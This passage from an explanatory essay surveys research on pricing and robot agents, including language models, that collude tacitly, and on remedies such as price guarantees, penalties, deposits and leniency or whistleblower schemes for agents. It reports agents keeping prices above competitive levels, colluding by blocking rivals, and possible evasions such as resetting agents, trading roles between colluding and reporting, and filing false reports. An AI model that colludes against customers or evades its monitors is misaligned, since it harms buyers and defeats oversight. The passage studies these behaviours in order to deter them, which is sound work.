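If that reasoning fails, the platform must pay a top-up of 34 per round, about two and a half times what it would earn from a 10 per cent commission on both sellers at the Nash price. The rule sets no end date, and Banerjee suggests limiting the guarantee to the likely length of a price war. The platform must also commit in advance, because it would rather not pay once prices have fallen, and sellers that doubt its promise can carry on colluding.

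A platform may not want to make the promise. In the standard test market, the two sellers together take in about 140 per round at the monopoly price and 139 at the Nash price, so a platform that earns a commission would gain nothing from ending collusion. Banerjee suggests that the law could require such platforms to make the promise. If sellers use several platforms, they can punish a price cut on one by starting a price war on another, so every platform would have to make it.

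A large buyer dealing directly with its suppliers could make a similar promise more cheaply. When the suppliers sell identical goods, the buyer can offer to keep buying the same quantity from the first supplier to cheat on the cartel, at the reduced price, which is below what the cartel charged.

The proof also assumes that competing sellers charge the Nash price whatever a rival does. Real competitors usually follow a price cut part of the way, and a seller could exploit this. If both sellers charge 1.47 and one drops to 1.20, the demand formula implies that seller earns 14.5 in that round instead of 22.3. A rival maximising its current profit would respond by dropping to about 1.37, which counts as the second price cut. The first seller could then move up to 1.37 and earn about 39 per round at the platform's expense, although nobody had colluded. Guaranteeing profit instead of revenue would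 remove this incentive, but the platform would need to know each seller's costs.

Price cuts from ordinary promotions or cheaper supplies could also trigger the guarantee. Banerjee suggests counting only large price cuts, or letting a seller tell the platform beforehand that it intends to undercut a cartel and wants protection. The second option is closer to a confession. No proof or simulation supports either proposal.

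Economists Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest proposed that a platform reward a seller's price cuts by sending it customers instead of money. The platform recommends a seller that undercuts the others, and keeps recommending it unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by a wide margin. Banerjee says this works very well in theory and in tests, but it shows customers fewer products and relies on there being only one platform.

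### When there is no punishment to fear

A guarantee against punishment is useful only if punishment keeps prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) doubt that it does, even among Q-learning agents. They trained 1,024 pairs in the standard test market, then stopped the learning and examined each pair. A one-round price cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But a longer plan, calculated from the rival's whole strategy, would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5 per cent on average.

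Calvano and colleagues reported a much smaller gain, 0.2 per cent, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that figure covers only changing one price and then returning to the old strategy. They also trained five pairs until the strategies stopped changing, as in the original experiment, and still found an average gain of 10.4 per cent.

Most of these agents could therefore have earned more by abandoning the high price, but they had stopped trying other prices. A bigger reward for abandoning it would have no effect unless they started experimenting again.

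Even an agent that is still learning may never discover a reward. Tran and Yu trained small language models against a rival that kept undercutting them unless they responded with a costly price war. The war would have been profitable overall, but in nine training runs the models tried it only 5 to 23 times per run, out of about 40,000 chances, and never learned to use it. The researchers then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war. All four runs of the main model learned it, though three used it only in situations like those where the researchers had forced it. An agent would probably need similar practice at reporting before a reward for reporting could influence it.

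### Immunity for software

Idowu and colleagues propose a leniency programme for the agents themselves. The first agent to stop colluding and hand over its logs would escape sanctions, and agents that reported later would receive progressively less leniency. Sanctions could include reducing an agent's reward, removing some of its tools, or excluding it from the market.

They also propose separate whistleblower agents. A peer agent would trade like the others but earn a bounty for reporting suspicious rivals. A shadow agent would only watch prices and messages. An adversarial agent would disturb the market to see whether coordination survives.

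Idowu and colleagues did not test any of these designs. The adversarial agent has the most supporting evidence because it resembles the forced price cuts described earlier. A shadow agent that watches prices is a screen, and would make the same kinds of mistake as other screens. Their case study of leniency is the two-stage price-drop rule, which involves no reporting.

Chica and colleagues penalised simulated Q-learning platforms for charging more than the market average, and collusion approached zero as the penalty grew. This shows that learning agents respond to penalties, but not that they would report each other to avoid one.

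A more complete leniency design comes from cloud computing. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) considers a client whose cloud providers might secretly agree to cheat. The first provider to report such an agreement to the client gets immunity from the penalty and a reward if the report is true. The informer must report after its partner has signed the secret agreement but before signing it itself, and can then keep pretending to cooperate. The design depends on having a signed agreement to report, which agents that collude tacitly would not have.

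### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three other ways to lower the prices set by the DeepSeek agents described earlier. The tests covered penalties and entry but not leniency, because the agents had no way to confess or report.

The first was a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. The second deducted expected damages from each agent's profit every round. The deduction grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and the agents saw only the reduced profit. The third added a new seller that chose its prices at random from a narrow range around 1.47.

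| | Average price, profitability prompt | Average price, selling-more prompt | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With the profitability prompt, the warning removed just over half the gap between the average price and the Nash price, and damages removed about 86 per cent. Six of seven runs still ended above the Nash price with the warning, and three of seven did with damages. With so few runs, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Garra also calculated the damages from the true Nash and monopoly prices, which a real authority would not know.

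The entrant had the largest effect, but it also changed the market. With a third seller present, two perfectly coordinated agents would have maximized their profit by charging only 1.56. The agents' prices ended up below the new Nash price, so they may have been pricing badly as well as competing harder.

Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the damages. An incentive may therefore work even when the agent is unaware of it.

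The warning, by contrast, was plainly visible. It seems to have lowered prices without changing how often the agents wrote about price wars. Garra reports that it reduced the number of sentences about price wars from 1,610 to 503, but the first count appears to come from 42 runs and the second from 14, or about 38 sentences per run without the warning and 36 with it.

### Paying agents to report

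The closest experiment to a leniency programme for language-model agents is in *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies robots rather than pricing. Ten simulated agents picked jobs from a shared pool and earned a reward of 100 for each job they completed. Small groups could collude by letting each other take the best jobs or by blocking other agents' paths.

Every agent paid a deposit on joining. The first to make a valid report received its partners' deposits and remained anonymous, provided it reported before the collusion did any damage. To discourage false reports, a reporting agent had to put down a second deposit, which it would lose if the report proved wrong.

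Without the joining deposit, all the agents colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini agents stopped colluding entirely when the deposit reached 1,000, and DeepSeek agents when it reached 2,000. At a deposit of 500, 53 per cent of GPT agents colluded, compared with 67 per cent when there was no reward for reporting. For these agents, the threat of losing the deposit apparently deterred collusion more than the reward did. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised collusion among DeepSeek agents from 63 to 85 per cent.

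Liu and colleagues also found that informers earned more than any other agent, but they had assigned one agent to report in those runs, so the result confirms only that reporting was profitable and doesn't show that agents would choose to do it. The collusion rates are better evidence of what the models chose. But describing the penalties may have discouraged collusion simply by telling the agents it was unwelcome, as the warning did in the pricing experiment.

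The robots also had an easier task than pricing agents would. They could talk to each other, and they colluded through arrangements that an informer could describe. An agent that had learned to keep its price high by watching a rival would first have to recognise that there was something to report.

### Would software make a reliable informer?

Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent may collude without any internal notion that it is doing so. The experiment with hidden damages suggests that this matters little for rules that act on prices or profits. It matters more for reporting, but an agent need not judge its own conduct to report it. A platform could ask the agent how a rival responded to each price cut, then judge for itself whether the answers point to collusion.

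Some language models can also describe their own cooperation, as the most collusive model Lee and Park tested did. A Q-learning agent cannot, but an auditor who has its Q-table can read its whole strategy and would learn nothing more from a confession.

Immunity also won't affect an agent's behaviour unless its objective includes the penalty. The simplest solution is to count fines and rewards in the profit the agent tries to maximise. But the firm writes the objective, and a firm that benefits from high prices could leave them out or give its agent no means of reporting. A platform could instead add payments and deductions to the sales figures the agent reads. Otherwise the firm itself needs a reason to have its agent report, such as its own legal liability.

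If penalties and reputation are tied to the agent, a firm can also escape them by resetting the agent or replacing it with a slightly altered copy. Deposits and penalties should therefore be tied to the seller's account, which stays the same when the software changes.

Another problem arises when competitors use copies of the same model. If two copies always make the same choice, neither has to fear that the other will report first. In the original confession game with a 40 per cent chance of detection, each loses 10 if both stay silent and 50 if both confess, so they would do better to stay silent. A reward of more than 80 for the first to report would make it better for both to confess. In practice, copies of a model often choose differently. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the bids of agents that shared a model.

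False reports are a risk whenever reporting pays. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes them unprofitable, but under their rules the reward grows in proportion to the deposit. Let D be the deposit, m the number of agents accused and p the chance that the platform believes a false report. The accuser expects to gain

p × mD − (1 − p) × D,

which is positive whenever p is greater than 1/(m + 1). Raising D does not change this threshold. An agent that falsely accuses one rival needs better than an even chance of being believed, but one that accuses four needs only a 20 per cent chance. The deposit for a report should therefore increase with the number of agents accused.

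A platform also needs a way to check reports. Liu and colleagues wait to see whether the accused agents behave as the informer predicted. That would not work well for prices, because an agent can correctly predict that a rival will keep charging 1.80 even if the rival is not colluding. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market would be a better check.

Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting. Under the two-stage price-drop rule, a protected seller earns about 56 per round and its rival 22. If the rule let them swap roles, each would average about 39, more than the 33.7 from ordinary collusion. Banerjee considers a similar scheme, in which sellers share the top-ups, and replies that no court would enforce the agreement. But courts don't enforce tacit collusion either, and agents that take turns have nothing to share.

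Liu and colleagues do not reward reports made after the damage has begun. That rule suits robots planning to block a corridor, but customers have usually already overpaid by the time there is evidence of collusion among pricing agents. A better safeguard is to keep the reward smaller than the fines on the other agents, so that the group loses money each time one of its members reports. The price-drop guarantee lacks this safeguard because the platform pays for it without fining anyone.

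An agent may avoid reporting collusion because its rivals could learn to punish informers. Anonymity helps in a large group, but when there are only two sellers, the one that did not report can tell that the other did. In that case, protecting the informer's income would work better than hiding its identity.
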